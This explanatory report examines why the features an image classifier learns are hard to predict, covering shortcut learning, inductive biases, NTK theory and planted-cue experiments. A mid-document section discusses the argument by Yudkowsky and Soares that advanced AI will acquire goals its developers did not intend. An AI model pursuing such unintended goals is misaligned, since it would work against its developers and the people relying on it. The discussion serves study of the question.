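# Why It Is Hard to Predict What a Machine-Learning System Will Learn: The Case of Image Features

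## Airplanes, ducks and submarines: the example and the question

An image classifier is a program that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as airplane, duck and submarine. Engineers build most classifiers by machine learning. They collect photographs labeled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes out the rule for telling the classes apart. The resulting program often works very well, but the engineers did not choose which properties of the photographs it relies on. It may identify airplanes by their wings, by the sky behind them or by some pattern that no person would think to look for, and the engineers can seldom say beforehand which. It is still an open question where this difficulty comes from and how far it extends.

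### How a classifier learns

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for its red, green and blue, so the picture contains 1.44 million numbers, and every pixel changes when the camera moves. A programmer can write a routine that sorts a list from the definition of sorting, but Krishna notes that there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm for recognizing a cat".

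So programmers write a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, and leave their values open. Krishna's smallest example has a picture of four pixels and three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant. With pixel values of 56, 231, 24 and 2, and dog weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, the dog score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

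The cat weights give −96.8 and the ship's score falls in between, so the answer is "dog". Other weights would give another answer.

Training is the search for weights that give good answers. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs, and a typical system already had hundreds of millions of them. The training procedure runs a few labeled photographs through the formula and measures the error, which is how far the resulting scores are from the right ones. It then computes, for every weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next few photographs until the average error stops falling. The procedure measures only the error, not whether the formula uses wings or feathers, so any property of the pictures that lowers the error will do.

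Engineers used to supply such properties themselves, in hand-written programs that turned pixels into edges, corners or other measurements before any learning began. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which stack many simple formulas in layers. As LeCun and his co-authors describe it, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects, without anyone having designed them. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, date the change to 2012, when such a network almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which had a thousand classes of object. The field quickly gave up engineering features by hand because networks that find their own do better. With only a few hundred labeled photographs, engineers usually start from a network that has already learned from other pictures and adjust it,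 so some of its features may date from before anyone collected the duck photographs.

Two words need keeping apart. A cue is a property of an image that goes with its class, whether or not any model uses it: sky is a cue for airplanes. A feature is a property that a trained model computes and uses. Anyone can list cues by looking through the photographs, whereas features come to light only when someone examines the model. (Many papers say "feature" for both.)

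Engineers check whether training has worked with a held-out test, in which they set aside some labeled photographs and score the finished classifier on them. Krishna advises running the test once, at the very end, because an engineer who keeps adjusting the program to raise its test score no longer knows how it will do on new pictures.

### What a classifier could go by

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks what a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes, and sorts the possibilities into four kinds. The shape of the garment defines the class. Pleats and shoelaces are likely signs that people also use. A sweater's fine texture is a likely sign that people ignore. Colors, fabrics or backgrounds may go with a class only in one collection of pictures, and he calls these spurious. The same four kinds apply to airplanes, ducks and submarines.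 The entries below illustrate them and are not findings.

| Kind of cue | Airplane | Duck | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Outline of fixed wings and a fuselage | Feathers, a bill | Outline of a long closed hull with a tower |
| Used by people | Sky behind it, metal skin | Reeds, still water, a green head | Open sea, dark color |
| Useful, not used by people | Slight blur from distance and speed | Plumage texture a few pixels wide | Fine pattern of foam along the hull |
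| Spurious | One photographer's watermark | The color cast of one camera | A caption strip from one naval archive |

Few of these cues can separate all three classes alone. Wings distinguish airplanes from submarines but not from ducks, and metal distinguishes ducks from the other two classes but not airplanes from submarines. A classifier has to combine cues, which increases the number of ways it could learn to separate the classes.

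Whether sky and sea are spurious features is arguable. Freiesleben gives background conditions as an example of spurious features, but the link between airplanes and sky isn't peculiar to one dataset, and people use it too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, though their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

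That difference matters more for prediction than who uses a cue. A core cue is part of what makes the object what it is. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly uses "core" only for an image's meaningful attributes, not those incidental to the task. A shortcut works on the training images but fails when conditions change. Sky is a shortcut, however natural it seems. Plumage texture is harder to classify, because it belongs to the duck but disappears when someone shrinks the photograph.

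Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds. He also speculates that the useful cues people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. If he is right, a table like the one above, which a person drew up by thinking about ducks, leaves out most of the cues a network might use.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose an engineer has 100 training photographs each of airplanes, ducks and submarines (all numbers here are invented). Rule A uses only the background. It labels a photograph "airplane" if the background is sky, "duck" if it is reeds or a pond, and "submarine" if it is open sea. Rule B uses only the object. Each rule is right on 285 of the 300 photographs, or 95%. Rule A mislabels airplanes at the gate, and Rule B mislabels objects that are tiny or half hidden.

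The engineer now collects 300 more photographs in the same way for a held-out test. Each rule should again get about 285 right, give or take about four by chance. A classifier that had learned Rule A would therefore score about the same as one that had learned Rule B, and a larger test would only bring both scores closer to 95%.

The classifier's answers on individual photographs give a little more information than its score. Since each rule errs on 15 of the training photographs, the two can disagree on at most 30, and when only one is right, it is A as often as B. An engineer who checked the classifier's answers on the few held-out photographs where the rules disagree might learn which rule it tends to follow. There would be fewer such photographs if the photographers had only caught airplanes in flight. A real network may also weigh background and object together, in which case the question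 becomes how much each counts.

A few well-chosen pictures distinguish Rule A from Rule B better than thousands of ordinary ones. Rule A labels a seaplane on a lake "duck", while Rule B labels it "airplane". For a duck against the sky, Rule A gives "airplane" and Rule B gives "duck". In these cue-conflict images, the background and the object point to different classes, so the model's answer shows which cue it follows. A submarine in dry dock is slightly different because its usual background is missing. Rule B still gives "submarine", but Rule A's answer is no better than a guess, because concrete and cranes point to none of the three classes.

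If an airport then buys the classifier, most of the airplanes in its images will be on the ground. A change like this, between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later used on, is called a distribution shift. Under this shift, Rule B works about as well as before, but Rule A fails badly, and nobody could have predicted that from the 95% alone.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a toy version of this experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All of them also work on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that the researchers wanted the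 network to use shape. When they placed the shapes elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, so it had learned position. People asked to sort such pictures typically go by shape, and the researchers warn against tacitly assuming that equal performance implies an equal strategy.

### Three things one might predict

An engineer about to train the airplane, duck and submarine classifier could try to predict its accuracy, the kind of cue it will rely on (such as object or background), or the exact feature it will use. Some of these predictions are much harder than others.

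Accuracy has the best record. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, showed for both pictures and text that the errors of small models on small datasets give accurate predictions for large ones. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, did it for networks that learn to match pictures with captions. They trained many smaller models and fitted the curve

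error = A · (C + B)^(−α) + E,

where C is the amount of computation, α sets how fast the error falls, E is a floor it never gets below, and A and B adjust the curve's height and its behavior at the small end. For a much larger run of a design called CLIP, the curve predicted 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, with a 95% interval from 78.8 to 80.4. Another team had already measured 79.2%. For a second design, MaMMUT, the curve gave 82.0%, and the model that the team released reached 80.3%, outside the interval. The forecast assumed that training would hardly ever reuse a picture, whereas the real run went through its pictures about nine times. That may explain the miss, although the CLIP run had reused its pictures just as heavily.

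Both runs used billions of pictures, far more than 300. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) describes this research as "relatively underdeveloped" for vision compared with language. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is fairly favorable to forecasting from small models, but it advises care in extrapolating and cites a survey that found such estimates hard to reproduce. The strongest claim this evidence supports is roughly that such forecasts often work. The forecast also covers only pictures like those in the test, and accuracy at the airport depends on which rule the classifier learned.

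An accurate forecast of a model's score does not necessarily show which pictures the model will get wrong. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 small classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. In their plainer design, each doubling of the network's size cut the error rate by about a tenth, and repeat runs typically scored within half a percentage point of one another. They then compared the mistakes of the smallest and largest networks of that design. Of the pictures misclassified by at least one of the two networks, only 35% were misclassified by both. The figure could not have exceeded 42%, because the small network made more than twice as many mistakes as the large one. Their accuracies imply that the small network correctly classified roughly one in eight of the pictures that the large one got wrong. The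 mistakes therefore shift somewhat even as the score improves predictably, though mistakes are only indirect evidence about features.

The kind of cue a network will learn is harder to predict, but prediction is sometimes possible. It depends on how reliably a cue indicates the class in the training photographs (its predictivity), how easily a network can extract it (its availability), and the biases of the architecture and training method (their inductive bias). Sometimes one of these is decisive. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken the position shortcut in the stars-and-moons task, and an engineer could have known that before training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple network and one artificial task, that an easy shortcut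 competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it. According to the same paper, how quickly networks learn the two kinds of cue is unclear in general. In the experiments in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, the training method strongly affected how much a model relied on core cues, so the photographs alone are not enough to predict what it will learn.

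Someone could correctly predict "background" and still not know the exact feature. Rule A could depend on the average blueness of the picture's edges, the smoothness of its upper half, or the height of the horizon. These features would give the same answer for most of the 300 photographs but different answers for an airplane at sunset.

Explaining a trained classifier is easier than predicting before training what it will learn, because engineers can experiment on it. For example, they can show it the seaplane and see how it responds. Freiesleben describes a more elaborate method, testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers gather pictures with and without some property, such as the color red, find the pattern of activity inside the network that separates them, and check whether adding or removing that pattern changes the network's answers. Researchers using this method found that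 one network used red, yellow and blue to recognize fire engines. But somebody has to think of the property and supply examples of it, so the method cannot identify cues for which people have no concept.

Explanations after the fact are also too easy to produce to count as forecasts. Once an engineer knows that the classifier relied on the sky, the reason seems obvious, since sky fills most of the picture and is easy to detect. If it had relied on the wings, the engineer could have found an equally good reason. Only a prediction made before training shows whether anyone could have known which feature the classifier would use.

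This report tests the claim that, before a classifier is trained, people can often predict its accuracy, sometimes the kind of cue it will rely on, and rarely the exact feature. The evidence comes from mathematical theory, experiments in which researchers plant cues, examinations of trained networks, case reports of surprises, and the few studies in which people were asked to make these predictions. The report also draws a comparison with human groups that reached solutions nobody foresaw.

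## Theory: what the training images leave open and what learning prefers

Predicting what a system will learn is hard partly because an enormous number of rules can fit the same few hundred photographs. But training favors some of these rules over others, so someone who knew all the cues and their strengths could sometimes predict which rule the system would learn.

### How many rules fit the photographs

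Suppose ten yes-or-no cues describe every photograph. Fixed wings, a sky background and one photographer's watermark go with airplanes. Feathers, reeds and one camera's color cast go with ducks. A tower, open sea and an archive's caption strip go with submarines, and metal skin goes with both airplanes and submarines. The ten cues can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways.

The 300 training photographs contain only a few of these combinations. Most are the usual ones, and some are mixed, such as an airplane at the gate with wings but no sky. Suppose 40 combinations appear, and photographs with the same combination always have the same label. A rule that labels every training photograph correctly must give each of those 40 combinations its training label. For each of the other 984, it can answer airplane, duck or submarine, so 3^984 rules, or about 10^469, label every training photograph correctly.

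A held-out test barely reduces the number of possible rules, because photographs taken in the same way mostly repeat the same 40 combinations. A labeled photograph of a new combination only divides the number of rules by three, so an engineer would need an example of all 984 new combinations to single out one rule this way.

Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) gives a smaller case. In a puzzle, 1 and 4 make 5, 2 and 5 make 12, and 3 and 6 make 21. One solver multiplies the first number by one more than the second. Another adds both numbers to the previous answer. Both rules fit these three lines, but on the puzzle's last line the first rule gives 96 and the second gives 40.

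### No free lunch and the Rashomon effect

For any combination missing from the training photographs, the 10^469 rules split evenly among the three answers. If the true rule were equally likely to be any of them, every classifier would be right a third of the time on those combinations, however it had learned. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it, every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible problems with two classes. A related theorem shows that every method does badly on some problem that another method solves perfectly.

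These "no free lunch" theorems imply that data alone never justify a prediction about new cases. The learning method must also favor some rules over others, and its preferences must suit the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a formula in which performance depends on how well a list describing the method matches a list describing the world. Each list has an entry for every possible true rule.

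The theorems' averages give every possible labeling equal weight, and nearly all possible labelings are patternless, so the theorems do not imply that classifiers must fail on photographs. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by 20 bits or more is below 1 in 500,000. When the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections, the labels shrank too much to have plausibly arisen by chance. They also separate the theorems from failures under distribution shift, where a classifier fails because the pictures are unlike its training images, as at the airport, and not because its method could never learn the problem.

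In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described what happens when an analyst looks for the best five of 30 measurements for predicting an outcome. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and typically many of them predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It is closer to an engineer's experience than the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over imaginary worlds, because it is observed in real data.

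As with Rule A and Rule B (object), a good score therefore does not show that a model has found the right explanation. Equally good models can still agree on most cases, as those two rules do on at least 270 of the 300 training photographs. The effect also does not imply that training is equally likely to produce each of the good models. How likely each one is to result from training is a separate question, which neural network researchers study under the name of underspecification.

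### Why training does not pick at random

Some of a classifier's inductive bias, its preference among rules that fit equally well, comes from the formula that the engineer chooses. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the cues, so a single weighted sum separates any two classes. Such a sum can split 1,024 combinations in two in at most about 7 × 10^23 ways, by a standard bound from geometry. Three classes form three pairs, each with its own split, so there are fewer than 10^72 linear rules. An engineer who chooses this formula therefore excludes nearly all of the 10^469 rules before training starts.

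A large neural network can represent every one of the rules, so its bias must be a preference for some rules over others. A typical rule among the 10^469 is a list of 984 arbitrary answers and takes about 1,560 bits to write down. Rule A, which answers "airplane" for sky, "submarine" for open sea and "duck" for anything else, is much shorter. Fewer than 2^100 rules, or about 10^30, have descriptions under 100 bits. A method that strongly prefers short descriptions would therefore choose from a tiny fraction of the rules that fit.

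Networks do seem to have such a preference, which researchers call simplicity bias. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, and that larger versions did so more strongly. The researchers also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and trained image networks on them. The networks learned rules compact enough for theory to guarantee much of their accuracy, even though the pictures had no visual structure. Some of the bias exists before training begins. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks with random weights also favored simple sequences, and Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis had argued in 2018 that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

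Short rules also generalize better, in a sense that mathematicians can state exactly. With n training photographs, a rule whose description takes K bits has, with probability 1 − δ, a true error that exceeds its training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For 300 photographs and 95% confidence, the margin is 25 percentage points for a 50-bit rule. For a 1,560-bit rule it is 134 points, which guarantees nothing. But if Rules A and B take the same number of bits, they get the same guarantee, and the guarantee covers only photographs like those in training.

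How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it, because a description can be short in one language and long in another. "Wings" is one word in English but a complicated calculation on pixels, whereas "the top rows are blue" is easy to express in both. A network starts from pixels, so a bias towards simplicity could favor Rule A even though an English speaker finds the two rules equally simple.

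Simplicity bias has a counterpart in the order of learning. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a sum of waves, and the networks fitted the slow waves before the fast ones. The slow waves are low-frequency functions, meaning that their output changes gradually as the input changes. Frequency here refers to the function the network computes rather than to the image, so spectral bias does not mean that networks learn blurry cues first. For example, a weighted sum of pixels that detects fine plumage texture still changes gradually as the pixels change.

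Depth adds a preference of its own. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked it out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013). In such a network each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole stack computes nothing that a single layer could not, but it learns differently. With two layers, the learned strength u of an association is the product of two weights, and each weight grows in proportion to the other. If s is the association's strength in the data, then

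du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The network learns each association slowly at first, then suddenly, and it learns stronger associations first. If one association has strength 2 and another has strength 1, and the learned value of each starts at 0.001, the network has learned only 4% of the weaker one when it has learned half of the stronger. A single-layer network would reach the halfway point of both at the same time, provided the cues are equally large and uncorrelated.

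### One step of training, worked out

These biases are easier to use for prediction once each cue is quantified. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's predictivity from its availability, which they define as whatever makes a model use the cue more than its predictivity warrants. They consider two sources of availability: how large the cue is or how often it repeats in the input, and how much computation it takes to recover.

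The simplest case has two equally common classes, airplane (y = +1) and duck (y = −1). Cue i appears in a picture as x_i = a_i s_i, where a_i is its amplitude and s_i is +1 if the cue points to airplane and −1 if it points to duck. The cue points to the right class with probability p_i, its predictivity. The classifier's score is the sum of w_i x_i over all cues, and training adjusts the weights w_i to reduce half the average of (y − score)².

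The slope of that error with respect to w_i is minus the average of (y − score) × x_i. With all weights at zero the score is zero, so the slope is minus the average of y x_i, which equals −a_i(2p_i − 1). One step with learning rate η therefore gives

w_i = η a_i (2p_i − 1).

The cue's contribution to the score is w_i x_i, and its size is

η a_i² (2p_i − 1).

Amplitude counts twice, because a cue with a larger amplitude gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger number. Suppose sky is right 85% of the time and has amplitude 4, while wings are right 90% of the time and have amplitude 1. After one step, sky outweighs wings by 4² × (0.85 − 0.15) to 1² × (0.90 − 0.10), or 14 to 1. A background could easily have that advantage, because repeating a cue across 16 pixels has the same effect as multiplying its amplitude by four. Sky therefore only needs to cover 16 times as many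 pixels as the wings, if each pixel repeats the same information.

The imbalance does not last in this model. Assume that the two cues err independently of each other and that η is 0.01:

| Training step | Contribution of sky | Contribution of wings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.008 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 85% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 85% |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 90% |
| Limit | 0.37 | 0.59 | 90% |

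The classifier relies more on sky at first because sky's weight has less far to move. Wings overtake sky at about step 205, and from then on the classifier classifies by the wings whenever the cues conflict. Multiplying a cue by four and dividing its weight by four leaves every score unchanged, so the best-fitting weights compensate exactly for amplitude. Only predictivity and the overlap between the cues affect which cue the classifier finally relies on.

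Training produces a sky classifier if it stops at step 100 and a wing classifier if it continues to step 400. Many engineers also add a penalty on large weights, which puts a weak cue at a disadvantage because the cue needs a large weight to affect the classification. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, sky stays ahead however long training runs once λ exceeds 0.24. Random noise in each cue has the same effect when its variance exceeds 0.24, because the variance enters the equations exactly as λ does. But noise hides a weak cue more than a strong one, so some of the extra reliance on sky is then justified.

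A theorem and experiments by Hermann and colleagues indicate that the compensation for amplitude can fail in nonlinear networks even without a penalty or noise.

### From two cues to whole networks

Two papers from 2026 extend this kind of analysis. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much training on one photograph changes a network's scores for others. The other scores change because correcting one score changes the network's weights. To compute the kernel for two photographs, one lists how fast each photograph's score changes with each weight, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. For a linear classifier, this means multiplying the two photographs pixel by pixel and adding the products. In extremely wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training, so mathematicians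 can solve the whole course of training exactly.

An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of scores across photographs that training corrects independently of the other patterns. Its eigenvalue λ (a different λ from the penalty's) determines how fast this happens. After time t, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error along that pattern remains. By the time a pattern with eigenvalue 10 has lost 99% of its error, one with eigenvalue 1 has lost 37%. Spectral bias, in its general form, is this faster correction of patterns with larger eigenvalues. In the example of sky and wings, the eigenvalues are 16.3 and 0.67, and the faster pattern is almost entirely sky.

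Lim and colleagues analyze a linear network whose training photographs fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water (common) and waterbirds on land (rare). They prove that the common clusters produce the large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps an advantage after training has converged. When the centers of the clusters are at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction is proportional to

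(share × length) / (variance + share × length²),

where "share" is the cluster's share of the photographs, "length" is the distance of its center from zero, and "variance" is the average spread within clusters. With lengths of 1 and no spread, a 95% cluster and a 5% cluster get equal weight. With a variance of 0.1 they get 0.90 and 0.33. Convergence therefore removes the imbalance only when the photographs within a cluster are nearly identical, which real photographs are not.

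They then checked larger networks. On a bird dataset, the patterns with large eigenvalues depended on the background, and on handwritten digits with a small patch added in one corner, they depended on the patch. In a pretrained 18-layer network, the labels that matched the shortcut fitted the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But the researchers had identified those shortcut labels by hand from the trained network's answers on test pictures, so the experiment explains a known shortcut rather than predicting one. They acknowledge that their proofs assume a linear network and simple bell-shaped clusters, and that part of the theory requires an infinitely wide network. A cluster with a center far from zero can also have a large eigenvalue but little final influence, so the order of learning may be a poor guide to the finished classifier.

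Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model training with the mathematics of how behaviors spread in a population. They treat each training photograph as a player with two strategies, which are to change the weights mainly through the core cue or mainly through a shortcut. The payoff is the drop in the model's error on that photograph, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Photographs also occasionally switch strategies at random. The researchers ask which mix of strategies the population has almost all the time as these random switches become very rare.

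If every training step uses all the photographs, the theory predicts that the system will learn the shortcut. The core strategy does better only after more than half of the photographs have switched to it, and random switches seldom bring the share that high. If each step uses a small random batch instead, the theory predicts that the system will learn the core strategy.

Li and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that they had colored so that color matched the class 90% of the time. Color accounted for 25% of the variation between pictures and digit class for 17%, so color had the early advantage. Networks trained on all the pictures at once (full-batch) reached 97.10% accuracy on the ordinary test, and networks trained on batches of 128 (small-batch) reached 98.06%. That gap is weak evidence about shortcuts, because color still helped predict the digit in the test pictures. Color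 alone could have given only about 90% accuracy, so both networks must have used the digits' shapes a good deal. More direct evidence is that a picture's effect on the weights still depended on its color after full-batch training, but on its digit after small-batch training.

The theory assumes one core cue and one shortcut, each with its own separate part of the network. The paper describes this model as coarse-grained and does not analyze how the two parts interact. Its conclusion about small batches also appears to conflict with the 2026 proof for the XOR model, in which training on random samples lets the shortcut suppress the true rule. The two results concern different networks and tasks, so they need not contradict each other, but an engineer could not tell from them which applies to airplanes and ducks.

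### The dispute over unintended systems

The same counting problem appears in a dispute about much more powerful AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an advanced AI will not end up with the goals its developers intended. Some readers have summarized the case as a counting argument: many systems would behave properly in training, most of them are not what the developers intended, and so the developers will probably get an unintended one.

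Critics reply that the number of systems proves little, because training favors simple functions and many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. They also cite evidence that training is fairly regular. For example, Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that paths of low error connect networks from separate training runs. Defenders of the argument answer that the simple functions may not be the intended ones, since data can contain regularities that people overlook.

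If training picked at random from all the rules that fit the training photographs of airplanes, ducks and submarines, no classifier could beat chance on held-out photographs, because every new photograph is a new combination of pixels. Classifiers do beat chance, so the critics are right that an argument based on the number of rules that fit must also include inductive bias, the tendency of training to favor some rules over others.

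But a preference for simple rules does not single out the intended rule either. If we assume for now that each of the ten cues lines up perfectly with its class or classes, the simplest rules that separate the three classes use two cues. Of the 45 possible pairs, 33 work, such as wings with feathers, sky with reeds, or a watermark with a caption strip. Preferring simple rules cuts the possibilities from 10^469 to a few dozen, but most of those are still unintended, since only five of the 33 pairs use the object alone.

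Those proportions depend on which cues are on the list, and training does not pick at random among the 33 pairs or the 10^469 rules. If sky and sea are far more available than wings and feathers, training may produce the same unintended classifier nearly every time, one that relies on the background. The book suggests that a powerful AI might end up with different preferences if developers trained it twice, but its concern about unintended results does not depend on that. Evidence that training gives consistent results makes prediction more feasible, but it does not show that the predicted result is desirable.

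Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't involve counting. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that rewarded slow population growth. Some beetles got worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, though one might have expected them to eat less. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people consider too narrow a range of solutions because they look for the ones that appeal to humans. One breeding experiment is only slight evidence about image classifiers, and evolution is not gradient descent. But the point about narrow expectations still applies, because every calculation with cues starts from a list that a person wrote.

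### The missing list of cues

To use the one-step formula, an engineer needs the predictivity and amplitude of every cue. Predictivity is easy to estimate for a cue that has a name, such as sky, by counting how often it appears behind airplanes and how often behind other objects. Amplitude is harder to estimate because nobody knows offhand how strongly a cue such as feathers registers in a grid of pixels, and that strength changes after each layer of the network. If the engineer starts from a network already trained on other pictures, that training has also changed the strengths.

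Researchers usually avoid the problem by constructing the data themselves. Hermann and colleagues build their artificial datasets from two cues of known strength, and Li and colleagues assume one core cue and one shortcut. Li and colleagues also prove that whenever a model is imperfect but not always wrong, some shortcut exists relative to the core cue. The proof constructs this shortcut from the model's own answers, so it does not help predict whether the shortcut will be sky, a watermark or a color cast.

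The neural tangent kernel partly avoids the need for the list, because a computer can calculate it directly from the photographs and the untrained network. For a very wide network, it gives the trained network's scores on new pictures, such as one of a seaplane on a lake. But that calculation amounts to training the network by another method, so the engineer would be computing the outcome rather than foreseeing it. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, which makes the forecast less accurate. The forecast also consists only of scores, so if the seaplane's highest score is for "duck", the engineer still has to work out whether the lake, the reeds or some pattern without a name was responsible.

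## Controlled experiments: planted cues and repeated training runs

Because nobody has a complete list of the cues in real photographs, some researchers draw their own images and plant known cues in them. They then train a network and see which cue it relies on, to find out whether the outcome follows a rule that could have been known beforehand. Others leave the images unchanged and train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Comparing these runs shows whether there is a single outcome to predict.

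### Cues that are equally reliable

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew 100,000 pictures of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together. For example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, so either shape or color was enough to identify the class. They trained two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on these sets. Then they froze each network and trained a decoder, a simple linear classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity.

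When color and shape varied together, the decoder identified color much more accurately than shape. When shape and texture varied together, it identified shape more accurately. The cue that was decoded less accurately sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the class perfectly.

Networks with random weights already showed the same ranking, with color the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features a model might use. This is a real forecast but a modest one, since three cues have only six possible orders. Being able to decode a cue also doesn't prove that the network uses it, because a network can carry information that never affects its answers.

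Their second experiment directly measured how much a network used each cue. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string contained an easy cue, which a weighted sum can pick up, and the other half contained a hard cue, which requires checking whether bits differ. The hard cue was right 90% of the time in every setting, while the researchers varied the reliability of the easy one. To see how much a network relied on one cue, they made the other uninformative. Even when the easy cue was right only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard cue, so ranking the cues by predictivity would have given the wrong prediction. The networks were small, and each was trained on 256 examples, with five runs per setting. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses the same design with simpler shapes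 and textures, and adds pictures in which the relation between objects is a cue.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple figures whose color, size, shape and orientation each perfectly indicated one of three classes. To see which cues the networks relied on, they then tested them on new combinations, such as a figure with the size of the first class, the shape of the second and the color of the third. A network's score for a cue is the share of all combinations on which its answer matches that cue. A network that uses only color scores 100% for color and 33.3% for each other cue, because each of those matches its answer one time in three by chance.

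All three architectures tested relied almost entirely on color: a plain fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The ranking of cues barely changed across ten random starts for each architecture. When color no longer indicated the class, the networks relied on size instead.

To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue by itself. Color needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even a network with 273,000 could not fully learn orientation. The 20-layer network relied on the cues in the same order. A random ordering of four cues would match one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence. The estimates also required training networks on each cue separately, which is a kind of trial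 run.

The researchers also investigated why the random starting weights made so little difference. They took networks that relied on a particular cue, changed the weights by varying amounts, and trained them again on pictures in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had relied on color returned to it even after large changes. Those that had relied on shape, size or orientation shifted toward color as the changes grew larger. Most starting points therefore seem to lead to color. The results did not match the ranking exactly, though, because shape came ahead of size by this measure.

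The results were less clear for photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age each indicated which of two classes a picture belonged to. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues did not fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labeled. Real photographs contain cues besides the ones researchers choose to plant.

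In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) used tiny black-and-white pictures from three classes. Each picture contained two cues to its class. One was a scatter of 27 pixels, which were spread evenly, gathered toward the center or gathered toward the corners. The other was the combination of three small symbols, which were plus signs and crosses. The symbols together also took up 27 pixels, so neither cue was larger.

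A network trained on pictures with both scatter and symbols scored 96% on the scatter alone and 33%, the level of guessing, on the symbols alone. Yet networks trained only on symbols reached 100%, while those trained only on scatter reached 99%. Learning the symbols took 849 passes through the data on average, compared with 95 for the scatter, so the networks trained on both had used only the cue that was quicker to learn, although the other was slightly more reliable.

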